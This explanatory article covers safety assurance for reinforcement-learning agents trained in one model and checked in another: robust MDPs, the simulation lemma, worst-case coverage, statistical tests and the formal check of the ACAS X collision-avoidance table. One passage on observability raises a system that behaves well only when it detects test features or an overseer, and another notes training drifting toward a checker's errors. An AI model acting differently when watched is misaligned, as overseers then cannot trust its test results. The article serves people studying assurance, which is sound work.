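# When an agent is trained on one model of the world and checked on another

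## What are the training model and the assurance model?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Trial and error with a real aircraft or a walking robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers usually let the agent practise in a model of its environment, most often a simulator. Before they deploy the agent, they or a regulator also want evidence that it is safe. Much of that evidence comes from a model too, because autonomous systems are often too complex for formal proof and testing them in the real world can be too dangerous during development (Corso, Moss and colleagues, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

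The training model, in which the agent practices, can differ from the assurance model, which engineers use to check it. They often make the assurance model more pessimistic or build it from different equations. An agent that does very well in one model may fail in the other, and neither result is enough to tell us how it will behave in the real world.

### A robot, a bridge and a road

A delivery robot can reach its customer by a bridge or by a road. A delivery over the bridge gives a reward of 10, or 0 if the robot falls off. A delivery by road gives a reward of 7, and the robot never falls. The operator accepts at most a 2% chance of falling per trip.

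The robot's state is where it is at a given moment. Taking the bridge or the road is an action. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each possible next state after an action. The payment is the reward, the total reward over a trip is the return, and the operator's 2% is the safety limit. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions based on what it observes, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected (average) return.

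Together, the states, actions, probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process, or MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R): a set of states S with a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less; a single trip does not need one. The best expected return from a state, V(s), satisfies

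V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose the simulator gives the bridge a 1% chance of a fall. The bridge is then worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 against 7 for the road, and training settles on the bridge.

The engineers who check the policy are less sure about the bridge, so their model allows any chance of a fall from 0 to 5%. Their model is a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, instead of fixed ones. Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game against an opponent, conventionally called nature, that picks the worst probabilities for the agent. The worst chance of a fall here is 5%, which exceeds the 2% limit, so the engineers reject the bridge.

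The rejection depends on both the wider range and the safety limit, which does not appear in the reward. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return anywhere in the set, calculated by replacing the sum in the formula with its minimum over the set. For the bridge, this is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, still far above 7. A robot trained for the best worst-case return would therefore take the bridge unless the chance of a fall exceeded 30%.

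### Three environments, three gaps

The training model is the simulator, learned model or task environment in which developers optimise the policy. The assurance model is the model, or set of models, in which someone certifies, tests or filters it. The real environment is where the policy goes to work, and neither model matches it exactly. If the real bridge has a 1.5% chance of a fall, the example looks like this:

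| | Chance of a fall | Expected return of the bridge | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training model | 1% | 9.9 | Yes |
| Assurance model | 0 to 5% | 9.5 to 10 | Not in the worst case |
| Real environment | 1.5% | 9.85 | Yes |

There is a gap between each pair of rows. The gap between a simulator and reality has the longest history. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the sim-to-real gap, and control theorists call it model-plant mismatch (*Alignment Monitoring*, 2025). *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a policy π as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where ψ is any measure of performance, taken in the simulator (ψ_s) and in reality (ψ_r). For the bridge policy's expected return, the gap is 9.9 − 9.85 = 0.05.

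The same subtraction gives the gaps for the other pairs. The bridge loses 0.4 from training to the worst case in assurance, then gains back 0.35 from there to reality. So the sim-to-real gap can be small even when the gaps on either side of the assurance model are much larger. The gaps depend on the policy as well as the models, and for the road all three are zero. Bounding the gap for every policy at once takes more mathematics.

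If the real chance of a fall is 1.5%, rejecting the bridge is a false alarm, because assurance has ruled out a policy that is safe in the real environment. The robot takes the road, and the operator gives up 2.85 per trip on average. If instead the limit is 6% and the real chance is 8%, the bridge passes, because the worst case in the assurance model is still 5%. This is a false pass, because the robot falls more often than the operator allows.

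The false pass happened because the real chance lay outside the range of 0 to 5%. Coverage is the condition that the real environment lies inside the uncertainty set. When coverage holds, a correctly done worst-case check cannot produce a false pass, because the real chance can be no higher than the worst case that has already passed. False alarms can still occur when coverage holds, and they become more likely as engineers widen the range to secure it.

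### How two models can differ

Liu and colleagues sort the differences by which part of the MDP they affect: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how states follow one another, or what earns reward. Some further distinctions matter when comparing a training model with an assurance model.

In the simplest case, the two models have the same structure but different parameter values, as in the bridge example. For a robot, these parameters include joint friction, inertia and the delay between a command and the movement.

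A deeper difference arises when one model assigns probabilities and the other only lists what can happen, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, suggests using nondeterminism for human behaviour, which is too complicated to predict in a model that people can still understand. The model specifies a set of things a person might do, and the safety property has to hold for each of them. An average over this set is meaningless because its members have no probabilities. The set alone also doesn't determine how pessimistic the model is. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, with the same uncertainty set, the agent can secure an expected reward of 75 if nature has to choose without seeing the agent's action, but only 55 if nature sees the action first.

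Models also differ in detail. The physics engine of Isaac Gym, a popular training simulator, does not support linkages whose parts form a closed loop, according to *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for humanoid robots. Modelers sometimes leave out detail deliberately. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a more abstract model can make verification easier and predictions worse.

Other agents are a further problem because they can react to the policy. The same proposal gives the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Test results from before that change no longer apply, and a simulator with fixed traffic behavior would not have shown the change.

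The time horizon also matters. A bridge with a 1.5% chance of a fall per trip meets a 2% limit per trip, but over 50 trips the chance of at least one fall is 53%. Errors in the model accumulate too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

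What the agent can observe may also differ. A simulator can give the agent its exact state, while real sensors are noisy, late or blocked. An overseer may be present during testing but absent in deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the possibility of a system that behaves well only when it detects features unique to the test. Unlike a wrong friction value, the overseer's absence matters only if the policy responds to the overseer, but in that case it can invalidate the whole test.

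One model can be more pessimistic than another in some respects and more optimistic in others. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), trained a controller for adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead, and restricted it to actions that they had proved safe in a separate model. That model is pessimistic about control. The car may close the distance only if it would still have room to recover after doing so for the longest possible interval between two decisions, and the proof covers every sequence of permitted actions. The model is optimistic about physics, since its cars follow exact equations of motion and never jump.

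In a simulator that followed those equations, the restricted controller crashed from none of 12,848 starting states after 1,000 training steps, although it fell too far behind the leader from most of them. An unrestricted controller with the same training crashed from 10,644. Fulton and Platzer then made the distance between the cars randomly shrink by 2 units with a probability of 5%, and the restricted controller crashed from 3 starting states. In a further comparison, it crashed from 18 when the probability was 25% and from 41 when it was 50%. The proof had ruled out all of these crashes. The algorithm also lifts the restriction whenever it detects a movement inconsistent with the model, because the proof no longer applies.

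### Why developers keep two models

Speed is the most common reason for using two models. Isaac Gym runs the physics, the rewards and the neural network's training together on a graphics processor, which makes the enormous number of practice runs practical. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) describes a typical sequence of training a humanoid's controller in Isaac Gym, testing it unchanged in MuJoCo, which has more realistic dynamics, and then running it on the physical robot. *Booster Gym* follows the same sequence but tests in both MuJoCo and Webots, since the contact forces in its training simulator are less accurate.

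A realistic simulator can also be hard to learn in. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explain why using Apollo, a large humanoid robot made by Apptronik. An agent usually explores by trying random joint positions. A bigger robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. They estimate that the required stiffness grows with the fourth power of the robot's size, while motor torque grows only with the third. Random exploration therefore soon drives the motors to their limits, and the agent learns little.

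Their remedy is to train a policy first in an idealised "support" simulator with no joint friction, no delay and no limits on torque or speed. During this training, a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture. A new policy then learns to reproduce those postures in a "validation" simulator, which engineers have tuned to match the hardware. This new policy is transferred directly to the robot. Despite its name, the validation simulator is a training model for the new policy, which goes through a full round of optimisation in it, so the hardware is the only test on which no policy has been trained.

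Models used for proofs tend to be simpler. Fulton and Platzer observe that detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify. Suilen and colleagues describe a related problem, that the number of states often grows too large for anyone to build the full model. The people doing the proof therefore use a smaller model and try to account for what it leaves out with sets of possibilities.

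A subtler reason for using a second model is independence. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, warns that such a program can agree with people on ordinary behaviour and still fail on the behaviour that training produces, because training moves the policy towards the cases where the program is wrong. The evidence so far comes from language models, and the survey reports that nobody has yet made the corresponding measurement for robots. Training does not push the policy towards the errors of a model that took no part in it, and such a model can expose behaviour that the first one hid, as happened with an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The second model helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. Both models of the robot's trip assume that nobody falls on the road, so the second doesn't help if the road ices over in winter.

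Finally, engineers may want the assurance model to err on the side of caution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks that it cover all safety-relevant effects and, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. These extra possibilities lead to false alarms, because the check can flag dangers that don't exist.

### What kind of guarantee can assurance give?

A worst-case guarantee holds in every environment in the uncertainty set. Two examples are "the chance of a fall on the bridge is at most 5%" and "the robot never falls on the road". A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure in a model whose probabilities are fixed, such as the 1% in the training simulator. The two are easy to combine, as in the check on the bridge, which took the worst case over a set of probabilities.

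A statistical guarantee comes from a sample of trials and carries a level of confidence. If the robot crosses the bridge 149 times without a fall, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below 2%, because a bridge with a 2% chance would produce that result less than 5% of the time. This test can raise false alarms even when no pessimistic model is involved. A bridge with a 1.5% chance of a fall is within the 2% limit, but it would pass the test only about one time in ten. A longer test that allowed a few falls would pass such a bridge more often, but more robots would fall into the river during testing.

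The trials also have to resemble later use. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) says that testing in simulation handles complicated systems more easily than formal verification does, but that the conclusions from such testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. Running 149 crossings in a simulator measures performance on the simulated bridge, however precisely the result is reported.

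Many safety tests give no bound. Corso and colleagues distinguish searching for a failure from estimating how probable failure is. Finding a crash shows that the policy is unsafe in that model, but finding none doesn't show that it is safe, because the search may have missed failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) classes such observed results as empirical evidence, separate from formal and statistical guarantees, and notes that they guarantee nothing about rare cases outside the test. It adds that even formal guarantees are invalid outside their stated assumptions.

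The assumption that the assurance model fits reality therefore needs its own evidence, and regulators of automated driving have begun to ask for it. UN News (2026) reported that the first global rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes an amendment, proposed in June 2026, that would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In November the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for qualifying such tools. The method assesses a virtual test environment's performance, development and use, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (2026).

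## How much can one policy's results differ between two models?

Engineers can check a simulator one step at a time by putting the robot in a known state, having it take an action, and comparing where it ends up with the simulator's prediction. But a policy's return, or its chance of a fall, depends on hundreds of steps, and small errors can add up. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on the total error.

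### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures the error in a single step by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same event. If one model gives the bridge a 1% chance of a fall and another gives it 1.5%, the distance is 0.005. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

For long tasks, we also need the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, no policy can have a return above Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1.

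Now run one policy in two models that share the same rewards but have different transition probabilities. Let P(s, s′) and P̂(s, s′) be the chances of moving from state s to state s′ under the policy, and let V and V̂ be its values in the two models. Each value is an immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The rewards cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

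The first sum is the error from the current step. At worst, the models disagree by moving a probability of ε from the best possible next state to the worst, which changes the average by at most εRmax/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the differences at later states, so it cannot exceed D, the largest difference at any state. Therefore D ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

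|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεRmax / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how much return a single step can affect, and the other from the number of steps over which errors add up.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. The bound therefore allows a simulator that is off by 1% per step to misestimate nearly the whole return. Errors in the reward matter much less because they don't compound. If the two models' rewards also differ by up to 0.01 per step, that adds at most 1 to the difference.

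Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They compared the models one transition probability at a time and bounded the return over a fixed number of steps. The discounted form above came later. They wanted to know how often an agent must visit a state before its estimates are good enough to plan with. In their proof, halving the acceptable error in the return requires estimates four times as accurate, and they prescribe sixteen times as many visits.

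### The tight form

The derivation above is too pessimistic because it charges a fresh error of ε at every step. After enough steps, the total misplaced probability exceeds 1, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of the overlap, the share of probability on which the two models still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ is left after t steps. In the worst case, the rest earns Rmax at every step in one model and nothing in the other. Adding this up over all steps gives

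|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ Rmax [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ].

(Lobel and Parr state it with a distance twice as large as total variation, so their formula has half their ε where this one has ε.)

For the same numbers as before, the bound falls from 99 to 49.7. No better general bound exists, because the returns in two very small models can differ by exactly this amount. In the first model, the agent always stays in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and its return is 100. In the second, it has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state with no reward that it can never leave, and its return is 50.3.

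The table shows both bounds for γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100.

| One-step difference ε | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors, the tight bound is almost the same as the original, so it helps mainly where the original was already useless. To keep the difference in the policy's results below 5, ε has to be about 0.0005 or less. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must now come from how developers train the simulator, since a sharper analysis of the same errors cannot help.

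Both bounds cover every policy and every pair of models within ε of each other, so the difference for a particular policy can be far smaller. Applying the equation for V(s) − V̂(s) to each later state in turn gives an exact formula, which Jamieson presents in course slides at the University of Washington. The difference is the sum of the one-step errors at the states the policy visits, discounted by when it visits them and weighted by how much the errors change the value of what comes next. The delivery robot's gaps were zero on the road because that policy never reaches the bridge. An average error over all states can therefore overstate or understate the difference for a particular policy.

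### Choosing a policy in the wrong model

Training picks the policy that does best in the training model, which adds a second source of loss. The chosen policy may look better than it is, and the truly best policy may look worse. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing a policy in the wrong model is at most twice the bound for a single policy. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so even the tight form guarantees almost nothing about the chosen policy.

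*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that an agent using a model to choose among candidate actions will pick the best one if that action's real lead over the next best is more than twice the largest value error. If the lead is smaller, the agent may pick a worse action.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight lemma to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before the ranking of two policies might seriously reverse between two models. A reversal is serious if a different policy scores higher under each model, by more than some tolerance in both. The effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps that matter. With ε = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 5, the limit is an effective horizon of about 25 steps. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, so a serious reversal is possible.

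### How far can the chance of failure shift?

Safety limits usually don't discount later steps, because a robot's fall counts as much on the last step as on the first. The overlap argument still applies. Over H steps, the share of runs on which the two models diverge is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε. The probability of any event during the run, including a failure at some point, differs between the models by at most that share.

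Suppose engineers prove that a policy fails with probability at most 1% over H = 100 steps in their assurance model, and that reality differs from this model by up to ε = 0.001 per step. Then Hε is 0.1, so the bound on the real failure probability is 11%. The exact expression gives a slightly lower bound of 10.5%. If the operator needs a real failure rate below 2%, a proof of 1% is enough only if ε is at most about 0.0001.

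Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. They also show that the bound is tight, using an example in which one system never reaches a certain state and the other has a chance ε of reaching it at each step. Another of their results limits how often an observer who sees a single run can correctly guess which of two models produced it, when the model was picked by a coin toss. With the numbers above, the best possible observer is right at most 55% of the time, so a single test run can look normal even though the failure rate has gone up tenfold.

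For a particular pair of models, the bound may be very loose. Bian and Abate, for example, simplified a weather model by dividing its continuous humidity variable into 1,000 bands. They used the simpler model to estimate the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. It gave 0.3654 with a stated error of at most 0.003, while the exact answer was 0.3658.

One easily overlooked condition is that the number of steps must be finite. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) notes that without a time limit, the chance of ever reaching a given state can differ greatly between nearly identical models, because the state may be unreachable in one and only unlikely in the other. If the chance of reaching it is one in a thousand at every step, the agent will eventually reach it.

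Second, when the models have different states, engineers need a suitable way to match those states. Some earlier work used a weaker definition of closeness that compares only whole groups of related states. Bian and Abate show that this definition can fail completely. They build a chain of states in which each state is almost the same as its neighbour but the two ends are opposites. The weaker definition puts the whole chain in one group, so it can count two starting states as close even though one is certain to reach a given outcome within two steps and the other cannot reach it.

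### A worked case with a quadrotor

The bound Hε assumes that every step is as bad as the worst one. Engineers who know why their models differ can get a tighter bound. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a point on the edge of its permitted area. The drone reaches any commanded pitch angle instantly in the training model, but in the full model a separate controller tilts it, and the tilt lags behind the command.

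This lag is the only difference between the models, so the error at each step is at most proportional to the gap between the commanded and the actual angle. Rabiei and colleagues add up these errors to bound the extra chance of failure. The bound is small if the controller starts close to the commanded angle and tracks it well, and if the policy doesn't keep changing its commands. It also stops growing with the length of the flight if the total change in the commands stays within a fixed limit.

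They trained the policy with a failure limit of 2.5% and then flew it in the full model from 100 starting conditions for each controller setting. Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also tracked worst. That agrees with the theory, but 100 flights are too few to confirm the limit, since a drone with a 2.5% failure rate would complete all 100 without failing about 8% of the time.

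Rabiei and colleagues suggest training against a stricter limit to leave room for the extra failures. This works when the extra failure rate is small. In the earlier example it was about 10 percentage points, so no training limit is strict enough to guarantee a failure rate of 2% or less.

### Robust MDPs

Adding an error margin at the end treats all states alike, but engineers often know which parts of a model they trust. A robust MDP builds that knowledge into the model. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory of robust MDPs because the best policy in an ordinary MDP can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people can only estimate.

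If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions from which nature chooses, the best worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

To evaluate a fixed policy, drop the maximum and use the policy's own actions.

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, so the distribution for each pair must be chosen independently of the others. This property is called rectangularity, and Iyengar proves that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over when it holds. But rectangularity also allows combinations of worst cases that never occur together in reality, which can make an agent too cautious.

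A safety limit needs its own calculation, because the environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the most failures. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) uses a version of the robust MDP with separate costs, each with its own limit. The recursion for the probability of failure has no rewards. The value is 1 in any failed state, and in every other state it is the highest average value of the next state under any of the allowed transition probabilities.

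Suppose the robot's bridge has two spans. Engineers believe the chance of a fall is between 0 and 2% on the first span and between 0 and 3% on the second. Working backwards, we get a worst-case chance of falling of 3% from the start of the second span and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.94%, from the start of the first. If the real chances are 0.5% and 1%, the robot falls on about 1.5% of trips.

### The coverage argument

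The case for worst-case assurance rests on a very short proof. Let U be the uncertainty set, let P* be the real environment, and let J(π, P) be the expected return of policy π in environment P. If P* is in U, then

J(π, P*) ≥ min over P in U of J(π, P),

because the right-hand side, the robust value, is a minimum over a set that includes P*. For the probability of failure, replace the minimum with a maximum and reverse the inequality. The training model appears nowhere in the proof. The policy could have come from a superb simulator, a terrible one or a random number generator.

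The same argument works one step at a time, which shows where it can fail. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses any function β that equals 1 in failed states and, in every other state, is at least as large as the worst-case average of β at the next state. β doesn't have to be the exact worst-case chance of failure. The paper assumes that the agent takes the safest action available, but the same check works for the actions of a fixed policy.

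Such a β is an upper limit on the real chance of failure, by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the chance of failure is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most β. Suppose the claim is true with t steps left. With t + 1 steps left, the real chance is the average, over the real next states, of the chance with t steps left. This is at most the average of β over the same states. That average is at most the worst-case average of β, which is at most β in the current state.

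Only the claim that the real average is at most the worst-case average depends on coverage, meaning that the real probabilities are among those nature could have chosen. If the second span really drops 7.5% of robots, the real probabilities are outside that set. The real chance of a fall is then about 8%, above the certificate's bound of 4.94%, and an operator with a 6% limit who relied on the certificate would accept the policy. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the engineers' arithmetic is correct and 4.94% is still the worst case in their set.

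The guarantee always holds when the set contains the real environment, and it can hold even when the set doesn't. If the first span drops 2.5% of robots and the second 1%, the real environment lies outside the set, yet the total of about 3.5% is still under 4.94%. If the real environment is within ε per step of some member of the set, then by the simulation argument the real chance of failure is at most the certified figure plus Hε. Using this bound requires knowing how small ε is.

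The proof also needs the policy's robust value, which is its lowest return in any environment in the set, or a lower bound on that value. Bossens and Nitanda train an adversary that adjusts the transition probabilities in small steps to lower the agent's return. They prove that the method converges, but after any finite number of steps the adversary may not have found the worst environment. The policy's return in the environment it has found may therefore overstate the robust value, so it can't serve as a certificate. Calculations within the set also can't show whether the set contains the real environment.

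### What the training model still affects

For a fixed policy, whether a worst-case certificate is true depends on the assurance model and the real environment. The distance between the training model and the assurance model instead affects which policies get checked and how many of them pass.

If the simulator gives the bridge a 1% chance of a fall, the trained robot takes the bridge and fails the assurance check, which has a 2% limit. Raising the simulator's figure to 40% produces a robot that takes the road and passes. The worst-case figures for the bridge and the road are the same in both cases because the assurance model hasn't changed.

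The simulation argument also gives a sufficient condition for a policy to pass. If the training model is within ε′ per step of every environment in the uncertainty set, the worst-case chance of failure in assurance is at most the chance in training plus Hε′. For example, a policy that fails 0.5% of the time in training is sure to meet a 2% limit over 100 steps if ε′ is at most 0.00015. If ε′ is larger, the policy may still pass, particularly if it avoids the states where the models differ.

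When coverage fails, the training model affects safety again, though indirectly, by determining how often operators rely on the parts of the assurance model that are wrong. If the road ices over in winter, the road's certificate is false whichever simulator the robot trained in. If the robot trained in the first simulator, assurance stops it at the bridge, and the false certificate does no harm unless someone then sends the robot by road. If it trained in the second, it passes assurance and drives onto the ice.

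The certificate covers only a fixed policy, so if the agent keeps learning after the check, it applies to a policy that is no longer in use. Trying many policies until one passes doesn't weaken a worst-case proof, because under coverage the bound is valid for all of them at once. With a statistical test, though, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. A robot with a 2.5% chance of falling on each crossing has about a 2.3% chance of passing the 149-crossing test for the 2% limit. If developers submit twenty such robots, the chance that at least one passes is 37%.

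## What did a second model reveal about an aircraft collision-avoidance system?

Large passenger aircraft carry a computer that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Engineers optimised its successor, ACAS X, in one model, and while it was still in development, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory checked it for the FAA in another. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes that check.

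### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The version for airliners gives only vertical advice. It can issue 16 main advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or give no advisory. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The designers wrote the problem as an MDP, with probabilities for how the two aircraft might climb, descend or turn. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. Dynamic programming then gives every advisory a score in every situation on a very large grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points, adjusts the scores for things like nearby ground, and picks the advisory with the highest score.

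No agent learned by trial and error here, but the table is still a policy that engineers optimised in a training model.

### Safe regions

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out what they call a safe region, the set of intruder positions for which following the advisory is certain to avoid a near collision. They did this instead of trying to simulate every possible future from every grid point.

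Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The checking model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards at a rate of at least a, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity g, until the aircraft reaches the target speed w. If the pilot does the bare minimum, starting from a vertical speed v below w, the aircraft's height gain after t seconds is

h(t) = vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating, and

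h(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

A pilot who complies more strongly will be above this path, so the intruder is safe if it always stays below or to one side of a puck that moves along the path.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching head-on at 800 feet per second. The climbing aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the intruder must be more than 500 feet away then. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart.

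Real pilots take time to react. During this delay, the checking model allows any vertical acceleration up to g/3 in either direction, so the worst case is a pilot who dives for the whole delay before starting to climb. If the delay is 3 seconds, it takes 17 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, and the aircraft must start about 14,100 feet apart.

The checking model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous equations of motion with discrete decisions, here the advisories. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision can occur in this model if the intruder is in each advisory's safe region when ACAS X issues that advisory. The proof covers every response the model permits, including those much stronger than the minimum. They also proved that a set of simple inequalities describes exactly the same regions, so a computer can check an advisory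 with a little arithmetic.

### Two sets of assumptions

The theorem is not about the ACAS X table, so the researchers could learn about the table only by comparing its advice with the safe regions. The two models behind that comparison differ in many ways.

| | Design model | Checking model |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | May climb, descend or turn, with given probabilities | Flies straight at constant speed |
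| Pilot before complying | Moves with given probabilities | May do the worst thing possible, up to g/3 |
| Later advisories | Count towards the score | Ignored, so each advisory must be safe forever |
| Motion | Approximated on a grid | Continuous |
| Aim | Few near collisions and few alerts | No near collisions |

The checking model uses more pessimistic assumptions about the pilot and later advisories than the training model, but more optimistic ones about the intruder. The comparison also assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly, whereas the real system relies on noisy sensors.

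The proof therefore does not cover encounters in which the intruder turns or changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time. That makes straight flight a sensible minimum test, but encounters with unexpected manoeuvres are among those in which pilots most need good advice.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

The researchers compared the table's advisories with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of run 13, the version of the table current in 2015. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region and some other advisory would have been inside. With a 3-second pilot delay, 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. With no delay, the share was slightly higher, at 2.4%.

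The other 97.7% of points on the grid were "safe or unresolvable". A point is unresolvable if no available advisory meets the safety conditions, for example because the aircraft are already too close. The 97.7% therefore includes some of the most dangerous situations.

The follow-up paper *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts the unresolvable points separately. It limits this part of the check to the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was yet in force. The table below gives the results in billions of points, for a pilot who may accelerate at up to g/3 before complying. The last column is the sum of the other two.

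| Pilot delay | Counterexamples | Unresolvable | Table's advice fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.43 | 10.42 | 25.85 |
| 1 second | 15.02 | 10.88 | 25.90 |
| 3 seconds | 14.95 | 11.59 | 26.54 |
| 5 seconds | 15.14 | 12.36 | 27.50 |

The last column shows why a slower pilot can produce fewer counterexamples. Delay makes the advice fail at more points, but it also leaves more points with no safe alternative, and those no longer count as counterexamples.

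With a 3-second delay, the advice fails at about 13.5% of these 196 billion points, much more than 2.3%. Neither figure is a probability of collision, because the designers spaced the grid more finely where they expected danger and the count gives an unlikely encounter the same weight as a common one.

### A real fault

In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate.

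If neither aircraft changes its path, the two pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When they meet horizontally, after about 22 seconds, the climbing aircraft is more than 1,000 feet above the intruder.

But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot complies at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending and is only 67 feet below the aircraft when they meet, a near collision that would not have happened without the advice.

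Jeannin and colleagues traced the behaviour largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table. "Do not climb" would have been good advice if the aircraft had met horizontally after 12 seconds, because levelling off would have left them about 445 feet apart vertically. The developers began improving the timing estimates as a result.

The fault came from an approximation in the design, so it helped that the checking model did not share that approximation. An earlier paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, contrasts its approach with a study by von Essen and Giannakopoulou. That study analysed an MDP based on the ACAS X design, so it inherited many of the design's assumptions, including its simplified motion.

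Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the ACAS X team had independently found a very similar "do not climb" case in its own simulations. A formal model was therefore not the only way to find such problems.

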